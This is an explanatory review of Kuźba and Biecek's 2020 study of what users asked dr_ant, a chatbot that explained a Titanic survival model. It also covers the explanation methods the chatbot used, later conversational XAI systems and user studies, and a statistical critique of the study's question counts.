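# Kuźba and Biecek's 2020 study of what people ask a machine learning model

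## Why the authors collected users' questions, and the explanation methods they started from

In *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?* (2020), Michał Kuźba and Przemysław Biecek studied the questions people ask a predictive model when they can talk to it. They built a chatbot, dr_ant, to discuss a model that estimates a person's chance of surviving the sinking of the Titanic, and sorted the questions from 621 conversations into twelve types. People most often asked why the model made a prediction and what it would predict if some detail were different.

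The study belongs to explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops methods for making a machine learning model's output understandable to people. Many accurate models are too complicated to understand directly. A random forest, for instance, combines the outputs of a large number of decision trees, too many for a person to keep in mind at once. XAI methods explain such models in a form people can follow, often a chart of the variables that mattered.

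Both authors came from MI².AI, a research group in Warsaw, and both had written software for explaining models. Biecek was an associate professor at Warsaw University of Technology and a data scientist at Samsung's Polish research institute. According to the programme note for his 2020 talk *Talk with your model!*, he had spent most of his career working on predictive models in oncology. His *DALEX* (2018) is a framework that brings together many explanation methods. Kuźba had co-written a Python library for one of the two methods that dr_ant used.

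Kuźba and Biecek posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in February 2020 and revised it there twice. Springer then published it in the workshop proceedings of ECML PKDD 2020, a European machine learning conference held that September. Biecek was one of the volume's thirty editors.

### The complaint about existing methods

Kuźba and Biecek argued that model developers were driving the growth of XAI and that hardly anyone had studied what end users need. LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known explanation methods, illustrate their point. *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages* (Staniak and Biecek, 2018) describes how LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one case. The simple model's coefficients then serve as the explanation. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide one prediction among the input variables. Both methods show which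 variables pushed a prediction up or down. Their designers chose to explain this without asking users, though it may well be what users want to know.

The authors added that when researchers did consult users, they tended to run an A/B test, in which each person sees one of two ready-made options and the researchers compare the results. Such a test can show which of two charts works better, but not whether people wanted something else, because they only react to what the designers have made. Kuźba and Biecek wanted open questions, so they let people type whatever they liked.

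Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, trace this complaint to Tim Miller and colleagues, who had remarked that XAI systems were mostly "built by engineers, for engineers". Miller had also stressed, in a review of research on how people explain things to one another, that explanation is normally a dialogue. According to Sokol and Flach, researchers had begun to design with users in mind by 2020, but few had acted on the point about dialogue, and most methods still gave everyone a single fixed explanation. Kuźba and Biecek also used dialogue to find out what people ask.

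### Who receives an explanation

XAI researchers call the person who receives an explanation the explainee. Explainees want different things, and Kuźba and Biecek took a way of grouping them from *Interpretable to Whom?* by Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018). Tomsett and colleagues argue that one should ask to whom a system is interpretable, not just whether it is. They define six roles, which a loan application illustrates.

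| Role | What these people do | In a loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | Build or own the system | The lender, or a software firm it hires |
| Operators | Give the system its inputs and receive its outputs | Staff who deal with customers |
| Executors | Make decisions that draw on the outputs | Senior staff who set the lending rules |
| Decision-subjects | Feel the effects of the decision | The applicant |
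| Data-subjects | Have their personal data in the training set | Earlier applicants |
| Examiners | Audit or investigate the system | Financial regulators, an ombudsman |

One person can hold several roles. Someone who follows a route-planning app is its operator, executor and decision-subject. In medicine the boundaries are less clear, and Tomsett and colleagues report debating whether the doctor or the patient is the executor of a treatment decision. People in different roles also have conflicting interests. An applicant wants to know how to get a better score, while the lender may fear that applicants who know this will game the system.

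Kuźba and Biecek described their target as the "human operator", and the label fits, since people gave the Titanic chatbot dr_ant a passenger's details and got predictions back. Anyone who entered their own age and sex was also playing the role of decision-subject, but no one was going to act on the result. Unlike a visitor to the chatbot, a rejected loan applicant has a reason to ask how to change the outcome or whether the decision was fair.

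### Earlier conversational explainers and the claim to be first

The closest precursor was a device that Sokol and Flach demonstrated at an AI conference in 2018 and described in *Glass-Box* (2018). Users scanned a printed card to play one of ten fictional loan applicants, then questioned the loan decision by voice or typed chat. Sokol and Flach had trained the underlying model, a decision tree, on German credit records. Glass-Box answered with counterfactual statements, which name a change to the applicant that would have reversed the decision. Their *Conversational Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions Through Class-contrastive Counterfactual Statements* (2018) gives the example of an unskilled applicant who learns that a skilled employee would have got the loan.

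Users had a good deal of control over these answers, but only within question forms that the designers had set in advance. A plain "Why?" returned the shortest counterfactual. "Why despite?" returned one that left out a variable the user named, and "Why given?" returned one that included it. With "What if?", the user proposed a change and got the model's new decision. The evidence on users was also limited. Sokol and Flach gathered informal comments from 6 experts and 11 visitors to a research festival, all of whom had shown an interest in the device, but did not count what people asked. Many liked the answers, and the most common worry was that they could not argue with the system or convince it that its decision was wrong.

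They advised other researchers to avoid building such a system unless they meant to deploy it. They recommended a Wizard of Oz study instead, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine, so that poor language software does not distort the findings. Kuźba and Biecek still built working software. Their paper also draws on theoretical work, including a protocol by Madumal and colleagues for dialogues in which the person receiving an explanation can challenge it.

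The first arXiv version of Kuźba and Biecek's paper claimed to be the first study of operators' needs in conversations with a machine learning model, and the first use of a conversational system to explore a model of tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns. Glass-Box made the second claim hard to defend, because its credit records are tabular and Sokol and Flach had already claimed in 2018 to be the first to explain a model's predictions through dialogue. By the third version, the only remaining claim was narrower, that this was the first study to use a conversational system to *collect* the needs of human operators. The published accounts of Glass-Box don't contradict that claim, since its makers sought comments on their device and kept no record of needs.

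### The two methods behind the answers

dr_ant needed to offer explanations so that people would have something to talk about. It could use two methods, one suited to what-if questions and the other to why questions.

A Ceteris Paribus profile (Latin for "other things being equal") shows how one prediction changes when one variable changes and the rest stay fixed. Write f for the model, x∗ for the passenger and j for the variable of interest. The profile is then the function

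g(z) = f(x∗ with variable j set to z)

where z runs through the values that the variable can take. For age the result is a curve, and for ticket class it is a set of bars.

A Break Down plot splits one prediction into contributions from each variable. The calculation starts from the model's average prediction over a whole dataset. The software then overwrites the first variable in every row with the passenger's own value, averages the predictions again and records the change. It does the same with the second variable while keeping the first in place, and so on through the list. If A(k) is the average after k variables, the contribution of the k-th variable is

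v(k) = A(k) − A(k−1)

After the last of the p variables every row is a copy of the passenger, so A(p) is simply the passenger's prediction. The intermediate averages cancel, which leaves

f(x∗) = A(0) + v(1) + v(2) + … + v(p)

or, in words, baseline plus contributions equals prediction.

In an entirely invented example, a model that uses only sex, class and age gives a 30-year-old man in first class a 0.40 chance of survival, against an average of 0.32 for everyone aboard.

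| Step | Average prediction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, nothing fixed | 0.32 | |
| Sex = male | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Class = first | 0.36 | +0.16 |
| Age = 30 | 0.40 | +0.04 |

His sex lowers the prediction, his ticket raises it by more, and his age hardly matters. A Ceteris Paribus profile of class keeps him male and 30 and changes only his ticket. Suppose the model predicts 0.40 in first class, 0.15 in second and 0.12 in third. Moving to third class would lower his prediction by 28 percentage points, although the Break Down plot attributes only 16 points to first class. Both figures are right because the Break Down plot compares first class with the mix of classes aboard, while the profile compares it with third class alone.

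Such profiles can also mislead. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, a chapter of the textbook Biecek wrote with Tomasz Burzykowski, uses the example of Henry, a 47-year-old man in first class whose chance of survival a random forest predicts to be 0.246. The prediction falls to 0.054 if his ticket is changed to second class and rises to 0.454 if he is made a member of the deck crew. But his other details stay the same, so the last prediction is for a sailor who boarded at Cherbourg with a £25 ticket, and it is doubtful that any such person existed. When variables are related in the data, changing one alone can produce cases unlike any the model was trained on. The chapter also warns against a causal reading, because the profile shows how the model's output would change, not how another ticket would have affected the survival of a man like Henry.

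### Why the order of variables matters

Break Down also has a weakness: a variable's contribution can depend on the order in which the variables are fixed. If class comes before sex in the invented example, fixing first class raises the average from 0.32 to 0.60, a contribution of +0.28, and fixing sex then lowers it to 0.36, a contribution of −0.24. The prediction is still 0.40, but being male now lowers it by twice as much as before. This happens because of an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. In this model, being male makes more difference in first class than aboard the ship as a whole.

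The contribution can even change sign. Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, explain a random forest's prediction of 0.964 for a two-year-old boy in second class. Second class lowers his chance by 6.6 percentage points when class comes before age, but raises it by 48 points when age comes first. SHAP and LIME also give different contributions for his class, +0.24 and −0.03 respectively.

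The survival records show the cause. According to *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*, another chapter of the textbook, 20.5% of the males aboard survived, but only 13.5% of those in second class, most of whom were grown men. Among boys aged 16 or under, the rate was 40.7%, and 11 of the 12 boys in second class survived. Second-class travel was therefore associated with a lower survival rate among males overall but a higher one among boys. Adding the separate effects of class and boyhood to the overall male rate gives 33.7% for boys in second class, which is 58 percentage points below their actual survival rate.

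There are three usual remedies. The software can take the variables with the largest separate effects first, which makes the chart readable, but the contributions still depend on the order. It can average each contribution over every possible order, which Gosiewska and Biecek prove gives the Shapley value, the quantity SHAP is based on. Averaging removes the dependence on order, but the reader can't tell from the resulting single number why class mattered. Gosiewska and Biecek prefer to detect the interaction and show age and class as one bar, so that being a small child in second class adds 53.5 points for the boy.

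How often this matters in practice is less certain. In their tests on 28 datasets, the detection method found at least one interaction in about half of the 1,400 explanations of random forests. It also found interactions in about 15% of explanations of models that cannot contain any, which they attributed to correlated variables, so the true share for random forests is probably lower than half. Even so, a chatbot that answers "why?" with one Break Down plot will sometimes present one of several defensible answers as the only one.

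### Local and global explanation

Break Down plots and Ceteris Paribus profiles are local explanations because each concerns a single prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, for example by ranking the variables by importance. Averaging the Ceteris Paribus profiles of many passengers gives a partial-dependence profile, a global curve that shows how the average prediction changes with one variable.

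The average can fit individuals badly. *Step 9. Ceteris Paribus*, a tutorial from MI².AI, warns that a complex model's local behaviour may differ from its global behaviour, especially for unusual cases. In *Partial-dependence Profiles*, also from the textbook, the age curves of individual Titanic passengers fall into three clusters. Predicted survival drops steeply before age 18 in one, declines almost in a straight line in another, and barely changes in the third. Someone who asks dr_ant how important age is could mean for their own prediction or for the model as a whole, and the two answers would be quite different for a passenger in the third cluster.

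## How the chatbot turned a question into an answer

dr_ant chose its replies by sorting each message into one of a fixed set of categories, which its developers had written in advance. It was already online in May 2019, when a blog post, SmarterPoland.pl's *xaibot* (2019), invited readers to type to the model, speak to it or phone it. The post described the project as still under development.

### From message to reply

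"What if I had been older?" is one of the example messages that Kuźba and Biecek give. It went through six steps.

1. **Web page.** The user typed the message into a chat page, or dictated it through the browser's speech recognition. The page sent the text to Dialogflow, Google's service for building chatbots.
2. **Intent.** Dialogflow used rules and machine learning to assign the message to an intent, the category that determines the reply. Here the intent was "ceteris_paribus".
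3. **Entities.** Dialogflow also extracted the values that the reply would need. This message contained one, the variable "age".
4. **Stored data.** The message doesn't say who "I" is, so the software looked up the passenger details that the user had given earlier. It also kept track of context, because a bare "30" could be an age or a fare depending on what came before.
5. **Explainer.** The chatbot's code sent a request to a web service that ran the explanation software. The service queried the model and drew a Ceteris Paribus profile for age.
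6. **Reply.** The user saw text and a plot, sometimes with buttons that suggested what to ask next.

The method suits this question well because "older" doesn't specify an age. The profile shows the prediction at every age, so the user can look up the one they had in mind.

The final version had 40 intents and 874 training sentences, or about 22 per intent. Kuźba and Biecek defined four custom entities, one for variable names and one each for values of gender, ticket class and port of embarkation. Dialogflow's built-in number entity handled ages and fares. Many messages did not ask for an explanation, and some intents covered supplying details, listing the variables or restarting the conversation. The paper gives three examples of how the software interpreted a message.

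| Message | Intent | Entities |
|---|---|---|
| "What if I had been older?" | ceteris_paribus | variable: age |
| "I'm 20 year old woman" | multi_slot_filling | age: 20, gender: female |
| "Which feature is the most important?" | break_down | none |

Users who did not want to enter their own details could play one of two ready-made passengers, film characters for whom the model gave different predictions. If users entered only some details, the software filled in the missing values, so they still got a prediction and the conversation could continue. The 20-year-old woman in the table, for example, would have been discussing a prediction based partly on a fare and a ticket class she had never mentioned.

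### The Titanic model and the retraining

Kuźba and Biecek trained the model, a random forest, with default settings. They wanted a model that people could not interpret directly and a subject that anyone could imagine. The random forest had an AUC of 0.84 and an F1 score of 0.73 on test data.

AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks cases. If one picks a survivor and a victim at random, it is the probability that the model gives the survivor the higher chance. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1, so this forest ranked about five pairs in six correctly. The F1 score concerns yes-or-no predictions and combines two quantities. Precision is the share of predicted survivors who really survived, and recall is the share of real survivors whom the model identified. The formula is

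F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which is high only if both are high. These are respectable scores for a model with no tuning, and a better one would have added little to a study of people's questions.

The chatbot's language software needed more work than the model. After putting dr_ant online, Kuźba and Biecek read early conversations to find messages that Dialogflow had misclassified. They added some of these to the training sentences and created new intents for requests they had not foreseen. The 621 conversations they analysed did not include these early ones, so the study did not count messages used to train the software.

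### Why the authors did not use a hidden person

Kuźba and Biecek acknowledged that they could have run a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person replies in place of the software. They built a working system instead because it would give them a usable prototype and let them collect conversations on a large scale. They collected 621 conversations in two weeks, an average of 44 a day, and a hidden person would have had to answer every message.

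Using a chatbot instead of a person lowered the quality of the replies. A person can recognise an unusual question and respond sensibly, whereas dr_ant could only handle requests that matched one of its intents. This limit could also affect the findings, since people may adapt their questions to what a chatbot seems able to answer.

### What carries over to another dataset

Kuźba and Biecek say that their architecture works for any predictive model and any tabular data. That is true of the components that compute and display answers. The chat page does not depend on the data, and a developer who keeps the Titanic data can replace the random forest with another model without changing the other components.

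The conversational part of dr_ant is specific to the Titanic, and someone would have to write it again by hand for another subject. A chatbot about loans, for example, would need new entities for income and credit history, new intents, new training sentences and probably some new replies. Adding an explanation method may also require a new intent with example sentences.

### Where the design breaks

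In the third example in the table, Dialogflow sent "Which feature is the most important?" to Break Down, a local method, so a user who wanted to know what mattered to the model in general would have received a chart about a single passenger. dr_ant could not have answered the general question properly, because its other explanation method was also local.

Questions that combine several changes are also awkward. A Ceteris Paribus profile changes only one variable, so it can't answer "What if I'm older and travel in a different class?" The user could enter a new passenger and ask for another prediction, but would have to think of doing so.

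It is also unclear how often dr_ant understood people. Kuźba and Biecek report how well the random forest predicted survival but give no accuracy figure for intent recognition. The retraining shows that early versions made mistakes, but it is unknown how many remained in the version people used during the study. Also, 22 example sentences per intent is not a lot when people can type whatever they want.

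### TalkToModel

In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) replaced the list of intents with a small programming language. Their system can combine the language's commands, which select rows of data, change values, make predictions and produce explanations. If a user asks how lowering glucose by ten would change the chance of diabetes for men over twenty, the system selects the men, keeps those over twenty, subtracts ten from their glucose values and computes the new probabilities. Slack and colleagues rejected intent classification because a system like dr_ant would need a separate intent for every such combination.

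The commands can apply to one patient, a group or the whole dataset, so the language can express both local and global questions about importance. If a question is vague, the system can still pick the wrong type.

TalkToModel also automated most of the adaptation that dr_ant's developers did by hand. Given a new dataset and a classifier, the software inserts the variables' names and values into sentence templates. This produces 20,000 to 40,000 questions paired with commands, which the software uses to train a language model called T5 to translate questions into commands.

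A further change concerns the choice of explanation. For questions about why, TalkToModel runs SHAP and several versions of LIME, then keeps the one whose ranking of variables best matches the model's behaviour. To test a ranking, it adds small random disturbances to a set of variables m and measures how far the prediction moves:

Fudge(m) = average of |f(x) − f(x with noise added to m)|

It does this for the top variable, then the top two, and so on up to half of the variables, and adds up the results. A ranking scores well if the variables it puts first affect the prediction.

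Slack and colleagues measured how often the system translated a question correctly, which Kuźba and Biecek had not done. They wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets and paid online workers to rephrase them. The best version of T5 produced exactly the right commands for 76.8% of the questions about diabetes, 66.4% of those about criminal reoffending and 63.5% of those about credit. For combinations of commands missing from its training data, accuracy fell to between 24% and 51%.

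They also compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard. The participants were 45 health workers, nearly all without machine learning experience, and 13 people with graduate-level training in the subject. Each participant answered five questions about a diabetes model with each tool. Of the questions they completed, the health workers got 91.8% right with TalkToModel and 66.1% right with the dashboard. They also completed more questions with TalkToModel. Across both groups, the median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. Almost half of the health workers' mistakes on the dashboard came from two questions about the most important variables for one patient, which they could answer only after finding the right tab and switching it to local explanations.

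### A language model that calls explanation functions

*Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that needs no training. A general-purpose large language model receives the user's message, the conversation so far and a description of about twenty functions, including ones that compute SHAP values, find counterfactuals and test what-if changes. The language model picks the functions and fills in their arguments, and separate software runs them. The language model does the job that Dialogflow did in dr_ant, but developers only have to describe the functions instead of collecting example sentences for each intent.

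Krjutškov and colleagues tested four language models on questions about a model of a building's energy use. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made exactly the right calls for 94% of one set of 100 questions and 93% of another. The researchers present this as an improvement on TalkToModel's 76.8%. A gain is believable, given how much language models had improved, but its size is uncertain because the two systems faced different questions about different data. Language models had also drafted 80 of the questions in each set, and the researchers then checked and corrected them.

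Three energy specialists then tried the assistant and a dashboard, answering five questions with each. Together they got all 15 answers right with the assistant and 14 (93%) with the dashboard. All three gave the assistant top marks for ease of use, but they had used the dashboard first and so had already practised on similar questions.

A second version, described in Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla's *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), explains a model that predicts heart disease. The language model never receives the results of the functions it calls. Fixed templates display them instead. This keeps patient data away from the language model's provider and prevents the language model from misreporting a result.

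On 343 test messages, the best of six language models chose the right functions and arguments 89.8% of the time and the worst 72.0%. Some of the errors resemble dr_ant's trouble with ambiguous questions. If a user forgot to say which patient they meant, the models should have asked, but two of them sometimes picked patient 0 or patient 1 without mentioning it.

### Whether conversation helps people understand a model

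Kuźba and Biecek called the conversational agent "a promising, novel approach" to connecting models with people, but they did not test whether dr_ant's answers helped anyone. Later experiments suggest that conversation makes it easier to find a particular fact about a model. There is much less evidence that it leads to better decisions, and some evidence that it can make people too ready to accept a model's mistakes.

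The heart disease study is a fairly well-controlled comparison, because the assistant and the dashboard used the same model and explanation methods, but it is very small. Barbu and colleagues recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds and excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI assistance or other bad-faith participation. The remaining five answered six questions with each tool, in an order that varied between participants.

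The clearest difference was on the question that dr_ant's design handled badly, which was which variable contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five participants gave the correct local answer with the assistant, while all five gave the variable that mattered most to the model overall with the dashboard. But the assistant confused one participant, who was asked to describe the predictive model and named Gemini, the language model that ran the chat, instead of the decision tree that made the predictions.

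Participants tended to rate the assistant as easier and clearer, with a median advantage of two points out of five, but at the median they trusted the two tools equally and were equally likely to use them again. All three participants who gave interviews wanted one tool that combined chat with a dashboard.

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju ran a much larger experiment, in which 306 participants each decided on ten loan applications. They first decided alone, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their minds. The researchers had picked the applications so that the advice was right on seven and wrong on three.

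One group saw only the advice. The other four could also consult five explanation methods, either on a dashboard or through one of three chatbots. The first chatbot followed a script and offered buttons. The second added prompts about the factors the participant had relied on in their first decision. The third used GPT-4 and let people type freely.

Two measures show whether people relied on the advice at the right times. The first is how often participants switched to the right answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. The second is how often they kept their answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

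| Group | Final accuracy | Switched when the AI was right | Kept own answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted chatbot | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Scripted chatbot with prompts | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and every group averaged below the 70% they would have scored by always following the advice. Worryingly, the last column shows that people with any kind of explanation gave up correct answers far more often than people with none, and those with the GPT-4 chatbot did so significantly more often than those with the dashboard. The chatbot users also had the poorest grasp of which variables mattered to the model and took the longest, averaging 62 minutes against 34 for the dashboard.

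Most of the over-reliance therefore came with the explanations themselves. The scripted chatbots did not differ significantly from the dashboard on this measure, and they resemble dr_ant more than the GPT-4 version does, although dr_ant let people type. The 11% is also tentative, because the researchers added the GPT-4 group after planning the main experiment and each participant saw only three applications on which the AI was wrong.

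In their tests, He and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding or trust between the dashboard and the scripted chatbots, although they write in their abstract that conversation can bring better understanding and higher trust than a dashboard. The only significant difference in trust was between people who had explanations and people who had none.

They suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. People who felt they understood the important variables did tend to keep fewer correct answers, but so did people whose own choice of important variables matched the model's more closely, by about the same amount. Some participants may have adopted the model's way of judging loans, including where it was wrong.

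In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) reported a small experiment with a different result on over-reliance. They deliberately trained a model on too little data, then asked 42 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals with its help. Everyone saw the same explanatory charts and knew that the model was imperfect. Some could ask a chatbot about the charts, and the rest had a fixed page of questions and answers.

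Participants' predictions missed the true number of rentals by 99 on average, compared with 121 for the model. Unlike the participants in He and colleagues' study, they had practised on cases where they could see the model's errors. But the chatbot made no detectable difference to their predictions, their understanding of the model or their ability to spot its errors. The results are preliminary, and with so few people the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Kruschel and colleagues also found that participants made only modest use of whichever kind of help they had.

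## What people asked, and how far the counts can be trusted

People held more than 1,000 conversations with dr_ant, and Kuźba and Biecek analysed 621 of them. All 621 came from a two-week period, and none were among the early conversations that helped train the language software. Kuźba and Biecek also left out conversations with wholly irrelevant content and those in which the user sent fewer than three queries. They don't say how many conversations each rule removed.

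The 621 conversations contained 5,675 queries, an average of 9.14 each. The median was 7 and the longest conversation had 83, so some very long conversations pulled the average up. The queries included details that users typed in, such as their age and ticket class, as well as questions about the model.

### The twelve query types

Kuźba and Biecek grouped similar questions by hand into twelve types, which they kept separate from the chatbot's intents. For each type, they counted the conversations that contained at least one such question. A conversation with five what-if questions added one to the what-if count, and a conversation with both "why" and "what if" questions added one to each count.

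| Query type | Conversations | Share of 621 | Example, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 73 | 11.8% | Explain the prediction to me |
| What-if | 72 | 11.6% | What if I had travelled in first class? |
| What do you know about me | 57 | 9.2% | Which of my details do you have? |
| Data exploration | 54 | 8.7% | Show me a histogram of a variable |
| Feature importance | 31 | 5.0% | How does age influence my survival? |
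| How to improve | 24 | 3.9% | How can I raise my chances? |
| Class comparison | 22 | 3.5% | Do women survive more often than men? |
| Who has the best score | 20 | 3.2% | Who is most likely to survive? |
| Model-related | 14 | 2.3% | How accurate is the model? |
| Contrastive | 1 | 0.2% | Why do these two passengers get different predictions? |
| Plot interaction | 0 | 0% | Change the chart you just showed me |
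| Similar observations | 0 | 0% | What about people like me? |

"Class" in "class comparison" means any category, such as men or women, not only ticket class. "Feature" means an input variable, and the feature importance type covers both local and global questions. Unlike the other types, "What do you know about me" concerns the conversation more than the model. People entering their own details could use it to find out what was still missing, and people playing a film character could use it to see which details came with the character.

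The table does not include everything people did. They asked about race, nationality and income, none of which the model used, although income is related to ticket class and fare. They also made comparisons by hand, entering one passenger, noting the prediction, then entering another. This is an unspoken what-if or contrastive question, so the counts for both types probably understate people's interest in comparisons. This matters most for contrastive questions, where the count is one.

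### What the counts imply

Kuźba and Biecek published only the counts. The percentages above and the calculations below are not theirs.

"Why" questions, the most common type, appeared in fewer than one in eight of the 621 conversations, and in only one more conversation than "what if" questions. That lead is too small to suggest that people were more likely to ask "why" than "what if". If the conversations were independent draws from a large pool of similar ones, the true share with a "why" question could be anywhere from about 9% to 14% because of sampling error alone.

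The drop after the fourth type is more reliable. Data exploration appeared in 54 conversations and feature importance in 31, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. The next three types, with counts of 24, 22 and 20, are too close to rank reliably.

The counts add up to 368. Every conversation with a question of any listed type adds at least one to that total, so at most 368 conversations can have contained one. That leaves

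621 − 368 = 253

conversations, or 41%, with no question of any listed type. This is a minimum, because any conversation with two types uses up two of the 368. At the other extreme, if every typed question had come from the same 73 conversations that contained a "why", the figure would be 548, or 88%. The truth must lie in between, and the table can't narrow it further. Some of these users may have entered their details, read the prediction and left satisfied, while others may have asked things that fitted none of the types.

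The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look. If a share p of all conversations contained a certain kind of question, the chance of seeing none in 621 independent conversations would be

(1 − p)^621

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.0048. A count of zero is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 0.5%, or three conversations in 621. By the same reasoning, the single contrastive question is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.8%. People rarely typed such questions to dr_ant, but the counts don't show that nobody would. If some people had several conversations, the independence assumption fails and the real uncertainty is larger.

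The ranking also depends on where Kuźba and Biecek drew the boundaries between categories. A class comparison can be seen as a what-if question, since both concern what happens to the prediction when one variable takes another value. Merging the two would give between 72 and 94, depending on the overlap, and would very likely put "what if" first. But a question about what makes someone more likely to survive, which they counted under feature importance, is close to "why". Merging all of feature importance with "why" would give between 73 and 104. "Why" and "what if" would probably stay near the top under any sensible scheme, but their order would depend on the scheme.

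### Who was asking

Most of the users came from the data science community and the community around R, a programming language for statistics. They lived in 59 countries, but 63% were from just five. Kuźba and Biecek disclosed how they recruited users, and proposed that later work collect questions from people with no knowledge of machine learning.

People who analyse data for a living often ask for a histogram or the size of a dataset, so this audience may have asked about data exploration in more conversations (54) than the general public would have. It is less clear what the public would have asked instead, but questions about basic concepts are likely. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) describes 40 conversations in which people who were not AI experts discussed explanations of a model's predictions with one of two chatbots. Of their 358 questions, 87 (24%) were about general concepts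 in machine learning and explainable AI. None of Kuźba and Biecek's twelve types is meant for such questions. The closest, "model-related", covers questions about the particular model being discussed and appeared in only 14 conversations.

Experience also seems to matter when the subject is a robot. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people videos and written reports of robots doing housework and collected 1,893 questions. The 76 participants with little experience of robots asked about details of what the robot had done in 23.3% of their questions, compared with 15.7% for the other 24. The less experienced group also asked about the state of the house about three times as often (9.8% compared with 3.1%). The more experienced participants asked more about how the robot made decisions and how it would handle difficulties.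 The experienced group was small, and Wachowiak and colleagues report no significance test for these differences, but the differences fit the worry that a technical audience asks a different mix of questions.

Experience with conversational AI may also affect how much people ask. In *Show Me How* (2025), 34 people used a chatbot that explained predictions of heart disease risk. The 20 who had used conversational AI before generally asked more follow-up questions than the 14 newcomers, who often just thanked the chatbot or agreed with it. If dr_ant's users were similarly experienced, a less technical group might have asked fewer questions of every type, and more of their conversations might have fallen short of the three-query minimum.

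### What users had seen before they asked

Kuźba and Biecek state that they did not prompt users to ask any of the listed questions except "What do you know about me?", the third most common type, for which the interface had a suggestion button. The button presumably accounts for some of the 57 conversations counted under that type, but there is no way to tell how many. Without this type, the total falls from 368 to 311, so at least 310 conversations, almost exactly half, contained none of the other eleven types.

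Suggested-question buttons don't necessarily have much influence on what people ask, but they probably had more on dr_ant's users than on the participants in *Show Me How*. Only 4 of those 34 participants used the suggestions, which surprised that study's researchers because an earlier stage of their work had indicated that users wanted them. The participants had set tasks and so already knew what to ask, which is the explanation the researchers favour. dr_ant's users had no task, and people with nothing particular in mind are more likely to click on a suggestion.

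Kuźba and Biecek also acknowledge that users may have seen a demonstration of what the chatbot could do, which they call a potential source of bias. They had told users to explore the model on their own, but this instruction would not have undone the effect of seeing someone else's questions.

The May 2019 announcement raises a similar problem, because at least some users had probably read its short list of things to ask before they typed anything. The post on SmarterPoland.pl listed three topics readers could chat about: their chances of survival, the variables that influence survival, and their options for increasing their odds. R-bloggers, which gathers blog posts about R, republished it. In a later post about the study, Kuźba wrote that he and his colleagues had shared the chatbot through an earlier post and gone on to collect over 1,000 conversations.

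The announcement's suggestions skew the counts less than one might expect. Two of them match types in the table, feature importance and how to improve, which came fifth and sixth with 31 and 24 conversations. The announcement didn't mention "why" or "what if" as such, so it can't easily explain why these came first. A reader could have turned "options that you have to increase your odds" into a what-if question, but the suggestions would have raised the two lower counts more directly. Without the announcement, the gap between the leading types and the rest might have been wider.

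### Questions the chatbot could already answer

A harder problem is that dr_ant had good answers for only some questions. Its two explanation methods suited what-if and why questions, which were the two most common types. The developers may have guessed correctly what people want to know, or people may have kept to the questions dr_ant answered well.

Kuźba and Biecek reply that they defined the types independently of the intents. This rules out one kind of circularity, in which researchers label questions according to the software's own categories. But users could still have changed what they asked after seeing which questions got a chart and which ones the software failed to understand.

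The counting method limits how much repeated questions could inflate the totals, since a user who discovered that what-if questions worked and asked ten of them still counted once. The order of the lower types is also mildly reassuring, because it suggests that people evidently did ask for things outside the two explanation methods. Data exploration came fourth, although neither method can draw a histogram of a variable or report how many passengers are in the data.

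The three-query minimum works in the other direction. It was presumably meant to remove people who opened the page and did little, but it would also have removed anyone who asked a serious question at once, got a useless answer and gave up. The remaining conversations would then come disproportionately from people whose questions dr_ant could handle. Comparing the discarded short conversations with the rest would show whether this happened, but Kuźba and Biecek report no such comparison.

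What people see can change what they ask. Wachowiak and colleagues found that questions about the details of a robot's actions made up 36% of those prompted by a written report but only 16% of those prompted by a video. The reports summarised a day's housework in a few lines, so people asked for the missing details, while the videos already showed how the robot had done the work. The basic reply from dr_ant was a probability of survival with no reason given, which naturally leads people to ask why. A system that showed its reasons along with the prediction would probably get fewer why questions, even from the same people.

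### A prediction with nothing at stake

Users' lives, money and jobs didn't depend on dr_ant's answers about the Titanic. The familiar subject surely helped to attract hundreds of users in two weeks, but it makes some of the counts hard to apply to other settings. Only 24 conversations included a question about how to improve one's chances, which a rejected loan applicant would be far more likely to ask. The questions about race and nationality suggest that some users were thinking about fairness even in this setting. Kuźba and Biecek rightly proposed repeating the exercise in law, medicine and finance to see how needs differ.

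dr_ant recorded how often people asked each kind of question, but not how much they cared about the answer. Wachowiak and colleagues asked their participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how important it was that a robot could answer each question they had written. Why questions were the fourth most common of twelve categories but had the second-lowest rating, 3.58. Questions about potential problems were among the less common and had the highest rating, 4.01. The gap is modest, since every category scored above 3.5, and the participants had only watched or read about the robots. Still, it is a reason to be careful about treating the order of dr_ant's table as a ranking by importance.

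### How the authors sorted the questions

The counts depend on people reading messages and deciding what kind of question each one was. Kuźba and Biecek don't report that a second person repeated the sorting, so there is no measure of how often two readers would agree.

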